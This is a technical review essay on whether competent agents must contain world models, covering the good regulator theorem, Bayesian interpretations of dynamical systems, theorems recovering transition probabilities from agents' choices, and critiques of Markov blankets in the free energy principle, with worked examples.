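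Suppose the weather around a greenhouse is cold half the time, hot 30% of the time and mild 20% of the time. The greenhouse is always cool in cold weather and warm in hot weather. In mild weather the gardener can make it cool by opening a vent or warm by closing it. If the gardener does each equally often, the greenhouse is cool 60% of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.971 bits. If the gardener always opens the vent in mild weather, the greenhouse is cool 70% of the time, and the entropy falls to 0.881 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so a regulator that minimises entropy never mixes outcomes in one state. The simplest good regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

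Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this is a weak result. The mapping may assign the same response to every state. If a closed window keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always closes the window is perfect, but its behaviour reveals nothing about the weather. The mapping also contains no prediction of what the system will do next. "Good" means only that the outcome is predictable, so a regulator that always freezes the room does just as well.

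The governor meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model once it has settled, because each load then corresponds to one arm angle. This fairly summarises how the arms behave, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about what the governor contains.

### When a system allows a Bayesian reading

If an observer can always invent a model for a system, we need a way to tell which models are legitimate. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a criterion. It defines an interpretation as a generative model together with a map that assigns to each internal state of the system a belief about the model's hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state is the Bayesian posterior given the old belief and the input. This condition applies only to inputs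 that the old belief does not rule out.

A simple example is a mechanical counter that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. The observer's model has a hidden coin with a fixed probability of heads, either 80% or 20%. Each head multiplies the odds that the probability is 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the observer takes a reading of k to represent odds of 4ᵏ, every click of the counter is a correct Bayesian update.

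The same counter also fits a model with a 90% coin and a 10% coin, where the odds are 9ᵏ. Nothing in the counter favours either model. The definition also does not involve the true process, so both readings remain consistent even if someone connects the counter to a turnstile and there is no coin.

The definition still excludes some interpretations. Suppose the counter sticks at 3 when another head comes up. The odds at 3 must then equal four times themselves, which is possible only if they are zero or infinite. A tail would move the counter to 2, and dividing zero or infinity by four changes nothing, so the odds are the same at every count. The stuck counter can therefore be interpreted only as a reasoner that was certain from the start which coin it had. But every system has a trivial interpretation under a model with a single hidden state, about which there is nothing to learn. Saying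 that a system "can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner" therefore means little without naming the model.

### Regulation that requires a copy of the disturbance

In control theory, part of a controller's structure can sometimes be inferred from its performance. Francis and Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976) shows that if a controller brings an error to exactly zero despite a whole family of disturbances, and still does so when the machine's properties drift a little, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

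When an engine has a constant but unknown load, a controller that opens the valve in proportion to the speed error can hold the valve further open for a heavier load only while some error remains. A controller that adds up the error over time and sets the valve by the total settles only when the error is zero. The total then stays constant, as the load does, so the controller's memory follows the same law as the disturbance, which here is the load. If the load rose and fell in a steady rhythm, the controller would need a part that oscillates in the same rhythm.

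Watt's governor does not keep a running total, and its speed drops under a heavier load. It does not meet the principle's condition, so the principle does not imply that the governor contains a model of the load.

Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connected the control theorists' models with interpretation maps. They showed that an internal model in the sense of the principle is a special case of Bayesian updating in which a belief lists the possible states without giving them probabilities. Control theory and theories of the brain can therefore share a definition of "model". The principle adds the requirement that the controller succeed against every disturbance in the family.

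### Goals that work like bets

Richens and colleagues require an agent to succeed at many goals rather than against many disturbances. Their environment has a finite number of external states, which the agent sees directly. Each action taken in a given state has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Their agent is a deterministic rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

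A goal is a sequence of simple sub-goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A sub-goal might be to take a certain action now, be in a certain state at the next step, or reach a state eventually. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

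Suppose a robot works in a room with a lever that opens a hatch with probability p. Someone gives it the following goal. Either turn left now, and afterwards pull the lever 100 times with the hatch opening *at most* k times, or turn right now, and afterwards pull it 100 times with the hatch opening *more than* k times. The first turn has no effect on the hatch. The robot can always get back to the lever, and no skill can change how often the hatch opens. The goal is in effect a bet on the number of openings, and the robot places its bet with its first move. If p is 0.5, the two sides of the bet have these probabilities:

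| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 49 | 0.460 | 0.540 | right |
| 50 | 0.540 | 0.460 | left |
| 60 | 0.982 | 0.018 | left |

An observer who asks about every k from 0 to 100 sees the robot switch from right to left at k = 50, and estimates p as 50/100 without having to see the hatch. Repeating the procedure with other states and actions in place of the lever recovers every transition probability in the environment.

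Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each pull adds two sub-goals (get to the lever and pull it, then see the required result), and the first turn adds one, so 100 pulls make a goal of depth 201. With p = 0.5 and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5/200) = 0.05.

Here the bound is loose. A perfect robot switches at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from 100p, so the real error is at most 0.01. An imperfect robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely side of a bet if that side's probability is at least one third. At k = 47 the probability of "at most k" is 0.309, so the robot must still turn right, and by symmetry it must turn left at k = 52. The estimate therefore lies between 0.48 and 0.52. For any failure rate below 1, deeper goals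 can make the error as small as one likes.

Under the theorem, agents that handle only short goals need not know about rare transitions. If the hatch opens once in a thousand pulls, the probability that it never opens in 100 pulls is 0.905, so the robot turns left for every k and the observer estimates p as zero.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need not know any probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such goals gives no useful bound on any single transition probability. Similarly, the bacterium that climbed its gradient with an inaccurate model only needed to rank running against tumbling.

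### How much the theorem settles

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to achieve a wide range of long-term goals must learn a model of the world. They tested their procedure for recovering this model from an agent's behaviour on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth and amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle.

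This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, since the policy yields transition probabilities that can predict the environment. It also differs from the interpretations of the counter, because an observer can assign beliefs and preferences even to a policy that acts at random, but such a policy could not pass the lever test. The model here describes the environment itself, and the agent's competence connects the two.

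Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A rule that contained the right first move for every bet would satisfy it just as well as an agent with stored transition probabilities. One could also object that the goals test almost directly for knowledge of those probabilities. To succeed at bets on how often a hatch opens, an agent must have information about how often it opens, and the proof makes this exact. But the proof needs surprisingly few such goals, only about n for each probability, and the agent need not be good at anything else.

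The procedure can also recover a mistaken model. If an agent's choices are good according to its own model but not in the world, the same questions recover that model's probabilities. If a robot wrongly believed the hatch opens 90% of the time, the procedure would return about 0.9. An observer therefore has to know that the agent is competent before taking the result as a description of the true process. This condition matters because Richens and colleagues hope that people could use recovered models to check the plans of capable AI systems.

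A complete set of transition probabilities can still leave the direction of causation unknown. Suppose each state has two parts, X and Y, and one affects the other within a single time step. Almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with either direction. An agent can reach every goal without knowing which is true, because planning requires only the probabilities. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent does need causal knowledge if it must adapt to enough changes in the environment itself.

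### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the external state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A randomising agent could hide its knowledge by tossing a coin between left and right for every k. Whatever p is, it would then be on the right side of the bet half the time, and its probability of success would be one half. That is at least half of the best possible probability, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can get by without knowing anything about the hatch. Cifuentes proved that below this rate randomising no longer hides p. The agent must favour the more likely side when the odds are lopsided enough, and an observer who knows the probabilities of its first moves can find where the preference changes. With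 N pulls of the lever,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ].

For p = 0.5, 100 pulls and δ = 0, the limit is 0.074, compared with 0.05 for an agent that does not randomise. As δ approaches one half, L grows without bound and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets, each between a run of successes and a run of failures, are enough for agents that do not randomise. Suppose the robot prefers to bet on seven failures in a row rather than one success, but on one success rather than eight failures in a row. If it has no regret, then p ≤ (1 − p)⁷ and p ≥ (1 − p)⁸, so p lies between 0.188 and 0.204. With bets of this kind, the error shrinks roughly as (ln n)/n, and the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

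The theorem still holds under partial observability, with the same bound as for randomising agents. This is odd, because it covers even a world in which every external state produces the same observation. It holds there because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will sooner or later take the right action in the right place without noticing, and each time it does, the hatch opens with probability p. Observations would not improve its chances. The only decision that matters is still the first one, and making it well still requires information about p.

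However, these goals concern external states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it, and someone outside the agent has to judge whether it succeeded. If the goals concern observations instead, an agent in a world with only one possible observation succeeds or fails regardless of what it does, so it can be optimal while knowing nothing. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities one could recover in general from success at goals about observations. Penalising delay might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

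An agent behind a Markov blanket gets no information from its observations about how often the lamp in the sealed room goes on. By Cifuentes's theorem, an agent that did well at every goal about the lamp would reveal that frequency in its choices. These facts are consistent because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds and does not explain how. Since such an agent could not have learned the frequency by observation, its designer would have had to build in the knowledge, or the agent would have had to be lucky in every bet.

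### What one optimal policy reveals

Most agents have far fewer goals than these theorems require. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that maximises a single reward and sees the external state. They ask how much an observer learns about the environment from being told the optimal policy.

With n now standing for the number of external states and m for the number of actions, a policy that assigns one action to each state can take mⁿ forms. The observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities. Take any world in which one policy is optimal, and a second policy that uses a different action in some of the states. Swapping the transition probabilities of the two actions in those states produces a world in which the second policy is optimal. The swap pairs off the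 worlds that suit the two policies, so under the prior each policy is equally likely to be the best one. Learning which one it is gives exactly

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,576 possible policies, and an optimal policy gives 20 bits of information about the environment. This figure is the same for any reward that varies between states, whether the agent adds up its reward over a fixed period, discounts later reward or maximises the long-run average.

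Twenty bits is a small part of a full description. This environment has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent transition probabilities, so even one bit about each would take 360 bits. An agent with one goal therefore needs much less information than the lever-pulling robot, which in effect needs a good approximation of all 360 probabilities.

The calculation also depends on the prior, which must treat all actions alike. An observer who already knew that one action usually works best would learn less from seeing it chosen.

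A policy that takes the same action in every state carries 20 bits, like any other policy. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who dismissed a constant response as evidence of a model, because the observer narrows down the possible worlds by learning that the constant policy is *optimal*, and must learn this from a source other than the policy itself.

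## Linear systems: does contact through a boundary make a Markov blanket?

A designer drew the boundaries of the light-seeking vehicle and the lever-pulling robot. Nobody designed a bacterium, so if it has a Markov blanket, the blanket must arise from physics. The usual reason to expect one is that a cell's interior and its surroundings affect each other only through the membrane. For the free energy principle to apply, this separation must produce statistical independence. Linear systems, in which every influence is proportional to its cause, are simple enough for us to check this exactly.

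### From a steady state to inference

Friston set out the argument in *Life as we know it* (2013) and has revised it several times since. One of the clearest versions is in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a system at *steady state*, meaning that its variables keep fluctuating but the probability of any given configuration stays the same.

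As an example, take an external state e, a blanket state b and an internal state m. Each decays towards zero and receives its own random noise, with a variance of 2 per unit of time. The blanket state influences the other two with strength ½, and they influence it equally strongly:

de/dt = −e + ½b + noise

db/dt = −b + ½e + ½m + noise

dm/dt = −m + ½b + noise

The steady-state distribution of this system is

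p(e, b, m) ∝ exp[−½(e² + b² + m² − eb − bm)].

The next step is to show that e and m are independent given b. No term contains both, so once b is fixed, the expression splits into a factor for e and a factor for m. In general, two variables in a Gaussian distribution like this one are independent given the rest if their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero.

Each blanket state then has a corresponding average external state and average internal state. In the example both averages are b/2, so an average internal state of 1 always goes with an average external state of 1. Da Costa and colleagues call the function from the average internal state to the average external state a *synchronization map*, written σ. It exists if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. If the connections are random and the internal states have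 at least as many dimensions as the blanket, this condition holds with probability one.

The last step is an interpretation. To each internal state m, an observer assigns the belief that the external state is normally distributed around σ(m), with the variance that e really has once b is known. The free energy is

F(b, m) = D[q_m(e) ‖ p(e | b)] − ln p(b, m),

where q_m is the assigned belief. When the internal state is at its average for the present blanket state, q_m equals the posterior p(e | b) and the free energy is at its minimum. In this sense the internal states look as if they infer the external ones. Da Costa and colleagues then divide the blanket into sensory and active states and find that the average active state, given the sensory state, also minimises free energy. They connect this to the way organisms keep quantities such as temperature near a set point.

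"Generative model" means something different here than in the earlier cases. The agent that overrated its sensor had a model q, which could be wrong about the process p. In this case the model is p itself, the steady-state distribution of the whole system, so it cannot be wrong about the process.

The result also concerns averages. In the example, the internal state at any one moment typically differs from its average by 1, so the average gap between the assigned belief and the posterior is 0.5 nats. A belief with the same variance that was always centred on zero would have an average gap of only 0.25 nats. So moment by moment, this internal state is a worse guide to the external state than a constant would be.

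### Three variables in a row

The example has a blanket because its influences are mutual and equally strong. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives the independence from a more general condition, the absence of certain direct influences. External states do not directly influence active or internal states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory or external states.

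The simplest test of this step is a one-way chain, in which the external state influences the blanket state and the blanket state influences the internal state, both with strength 1:

de/dt = −e + noise

db/dt = −b + e + noise

dm/dt = −m + b + noise

At a steady state no variance or covariance changes, which gives one equation for each. For instance, the covariance of e and b changes at the rate var(e) − 2 cov(e, b). Since var(e) is 1, cov(e, b) must be ½. The other equations give cov(e, m) = ¼, var(b) = 3/2, cov(b, m) = 7/8 and var(m) = 15/8. The covariance of e and m that remains once b is known is

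cov(e, m) − cov(e, b) cov(b, m) / var(b) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24.

This corresponds to a partial correlation (the correlation that remains once b is known) of about −0.04. Although e can affect m only through b, the two are not independent given the present value of b.

This happens because the internal state is a sum of past values of b, with older values weighted less, plus noise. Suppose that b is now 0 and e is now 1. The external state has probably been pushing b upwards, so b was probably below 0 a short while ago. The expected value of b a time t ago is −0.2t exp(−t), which is −0.074 at t = 1. The internal state m still reflects those lower values, so its expected value is −0.05, whereas it would be 0 if e were 0.

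Given b, e and m are only weakly dependent. The present value of b gives 0.13 bits of information about e, and adding m gives another 0.001 bits. Halving both influences shrinks the remaining covariance from −1/24 to −1/288. The dependence can be stronger in other arrangements. If b influences both e and m with strength 1 and nothing influences b, the partial correlation between e and m is 0.2, and m adds 0.03 bits to the same 0.13.

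In *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024) studied which independencies a diagram of influences guarantees at steady state, whatever the strengths and forms of those influences. They proved that, for systems of this type, including nonlinear ones, every guaranteed independence follows from pairs of variables with no common ancestor, where a variable counts as its own ancestor. In the chain, e is an ancestor of all three variables, so the diagram guarantees no independence.

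The corresponding rule for Pearl's networks gives screening in many more cases, and sneezing always screens the tissue from the flu. Each variable in those networks has a single value, whereas b in the chain has a value at every moment, and its present value leaves out the earlier ones.

### The present value and the whole path

Conditioning on the entire past of b does separate e from m in the one-way chain. The factorisation is the same one that made an agent's record of observations and actions a blanket, but with very short time steps. No factor contains both e and m, so they are independent given the path of b, apart from any initial dependence, which fades.

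The method fails if e and m both influence b. The factor for the next value of b then contains both. Comparing four arrangements, with the partial correlation of e and m in each, gives a less tidy picture than the word "blanket" suggests:

| Influences | Given the present value of b | Given the whole past of b |
|---|---|---|
| e → b → m, strength 1 | −0.04 | 0 |
| b → e and b → m, strength 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
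| e → b and m → b, strength 1 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| mutual, strength ½ | 0 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the present value of b is a blanket and its past is not. The movements of b reveal something about the sum of e and m, so learning that one is high makes the other likely to be low. (Mutual influences of strength 1 would have no steady state, because above about 0.71 the variables drive one another up without limit.)

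An agent with separate sensory and active states avoids the problem in the last two rows. The world influences the sensory states, the agent's interior influences the active states, and neither kind of state is influenced by both sides. So in any system with this interface, the whole path of the blanket separates internal from external states if the noise in each variable is independent. But the original derivation requires the separation to hold at each instant.

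### Biehl's critique and Friston's reply

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through the 2013 argument step by step. They noticed that the 2013 paper defines the blanket by the pattern of influences, while later papers define it by independence at the steady state. They constructed linear systems that have the first property but not the second, and others that have the second but not the first.

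A system given by Da Costa and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be:

de/dt = −e − 1.5b − 2m + noise

db/dt = −0.5e − b − 0.5m + noise

dm/dt = 2e + 0.5b − m + noise

Here e and m influence each other directly, and more strongly than b influences either of them. They are nonetheless exactly independent given b.

Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to a later lemma in the 2013 paper. According to the lemma, there is always a belief, determined by the internal state alone, such that the internal and active states move down the gradient of its free energy. If the belief may also depend on the sensory and active states, the lemma is trivially true, because the belief can then be defined as the posterior. The 2013 paper also infers that the belief must equal the posterior because the gap between them does not change with the internal state, but a constant gap need not be zero.

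Their critique doesn't affect work that starts by assuming its agent minimises free energy, as in the W-maze example. They also leave open whether the argument can be repaired.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They narrowed the claim to systems whose motion has a particular form, and said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, as when a neuroscientist averages many responses to the same stimulus. The restriction concerns *solenoidal flow*. At a steady state, the non-random part of a system's motion has two components. One pushes the system towards more probable states, against the spreading effect of the noise. The other, the solenoidal flow, carries it around among equally probable states, like a marble circling inside a bowl. The system with mutual, equal influences has no solenoidal flow, but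 the one-way chain does, as does any system that a flow of energy keeps out of equilibrium, such as a living thing.

For linear systems, a single equation connects the influences with the statistics:

J = (Q − Γ)H.

J is the matrix of influences, where J_em is the effect of m on the rate of change of e. H is the inverse covariance matrix, Γ is half the noise variance, and Q describes the solenoidal flow between each pair of variables. If Q is zero and the noise is equal across variables, J and H have zeros in the same places, so two variables that don't influence each other are independent given the rest. *Graphical modeling of stochastic processes driven by correlated errors* (2020) makes the same point and adds that unequal influences can leave H with no zeros.

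An older version of the theory had removed solenoidal flow between almost all the groups of states. Biehl and colleagues showed that this leaves the states in a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, so the world reaches the agent's internal states only through its active states. Without solenoidal flow between two groups, any influence between them must run both ways. Internal states cannot directly influence sensory states under the interface, so sensory states cannot directly influence internal states either. For the same reason, active states cannot directly influence external states. It is doubtful that "sensory" and "active" are still the right names for the states in this chain.

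The reply uses a milder restriction, which removes solenoidal flow only between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other.

### How rare the suitable systems are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many linear systems meet the theory's requirements. They studied systems with the full interface of external, sensory, active and internal states, a steady state and equal noise, in which each variable decays at rate 1 and influences the others weakly. To second order in the strength of the influences, the entry of H for an external state e and an internal state m is proportional to

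−(C_es C_ms + C_ea C_ma),

where C_es is the influence of a sensory state s on e, and so on. With several sensory and active states, the expression adds up over all of them. A blanket state that influences both e and m therefore makes them dependent, as in the second row of the table. The sum vanishes if no blanket state influences both, or if the terms happen to cancel. Higher-order terms then bring in longer routes, as they do in the one-way chain.

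The theory next describes the average motion of the external states as a descent on free energy. In the version that Aguilera and colleagues examined, this requires a blanket and also no solenoidal flow between any of the four groups. Even to first order, an influence of active on external states or of sensory on internal states creates such a flow, so only systems whose groups influence each other equally meet the requirement. Aguilera and colleagues consider this unrealistic for organisms, which depend on asymmetries between inside and outside to regulate their exchanges of energy and matter.

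In a commentary on this paper, Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when missing influences imply independence. If m has no direct influence on e, the two are independent given the rest if and only if

Σᵢ Q_ei H_im = 0,

where i runs over all the variables except e. In the one-way chain, the sum has two terms. The one for b is 0.220 and the one for m is −0.183. They nearly cancel, and the remainder, 0.037, is the entry of H that should have been zero.

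Solenoidal flow therefore doesn't rule out a blanket, and a full loop of perception and action can have one. Here is a system built to satisfy the condition, where s is a sensory state and a an active state:

de/dt = −3e + 3s − a + noise

ds/dt = −e − s + a + noise

da/dt = s − 3a + 3m + noise

dm/dt = s − a − m + noise

The external state e influences the sensory state s, which influences the internal state m, which influences the active state a, which influences e. The system has no forbidden influences. With noise variance 2, the steady-state distribution is proportional to exp[−(e² + s² + a² + m² − es − sa − am)]. No term contains both e and m, so the present values of s and a form an exact blanket. The system also obeys the milder restriction from Friston's reply, but it has solenoidal flow between e and s and between a and m, so it falls outside the version that Aguilera and colleagues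 tested.

Such systems are exceptional. With one variable of each kind, the interface leaves twelve coefficients free, including each variable's own decay. For there to be a Markov blanket, these coefficients must also satisfy one equation, and coefficients drawn at random satisfy it with probability zero. They may come close to satisfying it, as the small partial correlation in the chain suggests. Heins and Da Costa, who work within the free energy tradition, agree that influence and independence have no simple relationship in general.

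### Large, sparse systems

Defenders of the principle reply that living things have many more than three or four variables. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are hard to construct only in small systems. Its *sparse coupling conjecture* states that every sufficiently large random system in which most variables don't influence one another has a blanket. The paper cites a proof that, for many such systems, the probability of a blanket tends to one as the system grows.

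The reasoning of Heins and Da Costa shows where such a result could come from. The sum in their condition adds the products of matching entries in two lists. One list records which variables e has solenoidal flow with, and the other records which variables m depends on once the rest are known. If both lists are nearly all zeros, their non-zero entries rarely fall in the same place. If each list has 10,000 entries, with five non-zero entries in random places, the chance that every term in the sum is zero is 99.75%. With five non-zero entries out of 100, the chance is 77%.

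There are two reasons for caution. First, the second list is a row of H, so the argument assumes that m is independent of most variables given the rest, which is much of what one hoped to prove. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether this is fair depends on what one assumes about real systems. Second, the probability is for a single pair of variables. A thousand external and a thousand internal states make a million pairs, and at the rate above about 2,500 of them would fail. Interactions between neighbours in space could keep the failures close to the boundary, where a thicker blanket would include the variables involved, but the result would then depend on the system's physical arrangement as well as its size.

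The second-order formula of Aguilera and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It gives zero for any pair of external and internal states when no blanket state influences both, which is the case for most pairs in a large system with short-range interactions. The two sides disagree more about which systems are typical than about the mathematics. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) found that sparse connections did not guarantee blankets in two standard models from physics, one of them made of coupled chaotic Lorenz systems. Whether sparse connections produce blankets in a nonlinear system more like a living cell needs to be tested separately.

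### The average flow and the change of the average

Aguilera and colleagues' second objection would apply even if every system had a blanket. The derivation needs to establish how the most likely external state, given the blanket, changes over time. It instead calculates the *average flow*, which is the average rate of change of the external state over all the moments when the blanket has a certain value. These are different quantities. For example, every pupil in a school's third year ages by a year each year, but the average age of the third year stays the same.

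Their example is a pair of variables that spirals in towards zero:

de/dt = −e + 1.2b + noise

db/dt = −e − b + noise

With noise variance 2, the most likely value of e is 0.048b. At moments when b is 1, the average flow of e is 1.15, away from zero. But b is falling on average at those moments, so the most likely value of e falls at a rate of 0.05. Compared with that rate, the average flow has the wrong direction and is more than twenty times too large.

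The system with mutual influences of strength ½, which meets every requirement, has a different mismatch. The average flow of e is −b/2 + b/2 = 0 at any value of b, yet the most likely external state, b/2, moves whenever b does.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some minimal notes on notation and minima*, concede that the average of the flow is not the flow of the average. They trace the confusion to an unfortunate choice of symbols in a 2020 paper, and say that the free energy principle needs only the claim about average flow. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way.

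Aguilera and colleagues had already considered this weaker reading and objected that an average flow disregards how the system arrived at its present state, so it can be a misleading guide to what the system will do next, as it is for the spiral. The weaker reading removes the mathematical error but also much of the principle's predictive power. Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, accept a modest role for the principle. They call the inference "a useful explanatory fiction" and say that they stipulate the match between belief and posterior, because a system is, nearly by definition, at its average state on average. They argue that the description is still valuable because a gradient of free energy can be easier to work with than the full dynamics of two coupled systems.

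### Blankets made of paths

Given the right interface, the whole path of the blanket separates internal from external states, so several researchers now define blankets over paths. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that looks for such blankets in data. It assumes that a few hidden variables with a blanket structure drive all the observations, and that each observed element depends on only one of them. It labels each element as internal, blanket or external. Labels can change over time, but never directly from internal to external, so the method can follow a travelling wave whose boundary moves through the material. Because the algorithm assumes a blanket structure, finding one is not evidence that the system has an exact blanket.

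Paths restore the independence, but not the rest of the derivation. In the one-way chain, the average internal state given the past of b is a fading sum of past values, all counted positively. The best estimate of the external state from the same past is

0.414 × [b − 0.414 × (a faster-fading sum of the past values of b)].

This estimate gives positive weight to the present value of b and negative weight to its past values, because a recent rise in b indicates that e is high. Suppose that b has been at 0 for a long time, so that the average internal state and the best estimate of e are both 0. If b then jumps to 1, the best estimate of e immediately becomes 0.414, while the average internal state is still 0. The same average internal state now corresponds to two different estimates, 0 and 0.414, so no synchronization map exists.

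An internal state could track e only if it responded to changes in b as well as to b's level. The chain's internal state does not, although a perfect path blanket surrounds it. By contrast, at the level of present values, the chain has a map (multiplying the average internal state by 4/7) but no blanket. Aguilera and colleagues noted that in linear systems neither a map nor a blanket requires the other. Friston and colleagues say that much of their account carries over to paths "with many modifications", which for the chain would have to include an internal state with a better memory.

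## Self-copying chemical spots: a test for Markov blankets

The linear systems have no parts that grow or reproduce. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, looked for blankets in a simulated chemical reaction that forms self-copying spots. Friston has argued that systems coupled by short-range forces should generally have Markov blankets, and the spots seem good candidates. They are compact and exchange material with their surroundings, and Pearson knew exactly which equations produce them.

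### A reaction that makes spots

The simulation uses the Gray–Scott model, a pair of equations for two chemicals, U and V, on a flat surface. One molecule of U reacts with two of V to make three of V, so V multiplies as long as it has U to consume. With u and v for the concentrations,

∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, which is twice as fast for U as for V, and uv² is the reaction. Fresh U flows in everywhere at a rate set by F, and V disappears at the rate F + k. Pearson used F = 0.018 and k = 0.055. Leaving diffusion aside, V grows in fresh substrate (u = 1) only if v² exceeds 0.073v, so v must be above 0.073. A trace of V dies out, while a larger patch consumes the U around it and becomes a spot.

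Pearson showed in 1993 that these spots grow, stretch and split in two. In a crowded field they compete for U, and some die for lack of it. In the new simulation, the spots' median age was 1,265 time units at division and 555 at death.

### Interior, exterior and boundary

A program picked out the spots by marking every pixel with v above a cutoff, finding the peaks of v, drawing lines along the valleys between neighbouring peaks, and merging pieces that overlapped so much that they probably belonged to one spot. A typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels in a field 1,024 pixels wide. Pearson took 500 snapshots of one long run, which gave 96,315 examples of spots, about 190 per snapshot.

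The interior state of a spot was the average v in its core, and the exterior state was the average v in a 24-pixel-wide ring just outside its outline. Pearson used the flux, the net amounts of U and V that diffuse across the outline, as the boundary state. If the flux is a Markov blanket, the interior should carry no information about the exterior among spots with the same flux.

Friston's account also calls for a blanket that changes slowly and has distinct sensory and active sides. The spots moved only about 3% of their radius in the time the background takes to settle, but the flux changed no more slowly than the exterior did. U flowed in and V flowed out in every example. Pearson notes that this resemblance to sensing and acting follows almost automatically from defining a spot as a place with a lot of V and little U.

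### What happened when Pearson held the flux fixed

The correlation between interior and exterior was −0.24, so spots with more V in the core tended to have less V around them. Controlling for flux weakened the correlation to −0.19, which lowered the shared variance (the squared correlation) by 38%. Three further sets of independent runs gave reductions of 38% to 40%, whereas an effective blanket would have removed nearly all of the shared variance.

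Correlation measures only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information between interior and exterior. Without conditioning, it was 0.075 nats, compared with 0.03 for a linear (Gaussian) relationship with the same correlation. Conditioning on the flux raised it to 0.130 nats, and raised it in all 20 random subsamples. Pearson also sorted spots from the independent runs into 20 groups by flux. In 17 of the groups, interior and exterior were more strongly related than in the whole population.

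Pearson checked whether crowding, age, size, differences between family lines or field-wide fluctuations could explain the dependence, and none did. A second way of picking out spots, with a single fixed cutoff, gave a linear effect that ranged from −0.07 to −0.26 depending on how touching spots were treated. The nonlinear result varied less, with a rise from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

### Why flux is a collider

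A *collider* is a variable that two other variables both influence, such as sneezing in the example of flu and hay fever. Fixing its value can make its causes dependent.

If you roll a red die and a blue die, the red number gives no information about the blue one. But once you know the difference between them, the red number determines the blue one. For example, if red minus blue is 2 and red is 5, blue must be 3. Given the difference, the red number provides an average of 1.31 nats of information about the blue one.

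Flux across a spot's outline is much like the difference between the dice, because the rate of diffusion depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. Among spots with the same flux, a higher concentration inside has to go with a higher one outside, or with some other compensating change. Pearson tested this explanation by conditioning on the concentrations of U and V at the outline itself. Each side can affect the other through these concentrations, so holding them fixed should block some of the influence. The dependence fell as expected, but only to 0.061 nats, about a fifth below its unconditioned value.

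### A thicker boundary

Pearson then asked how much of the surrounding field one must know to make the interior independent of everything further out. An early test was flawed because it in effect conditioned on the exterior itself. It used the average u in seven thin shells around the spot, and these shells lay inside the ring that defined the exterior. Conditioning on them lowered the dependence from 0.134 nats to 0.001, but conditioning on a noisy copy of the exterior state lowered it nearly as much.

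The corrected test used a band around the spot and measured the exterior only beyond the band. As a control, Pearson repeated it on discs of the same size in places with no spot. The table gives the dependence that remained, in nats. (Estimates slightly below zero are noise.)

| Place | No band, only flux | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band | 40-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
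| Around empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

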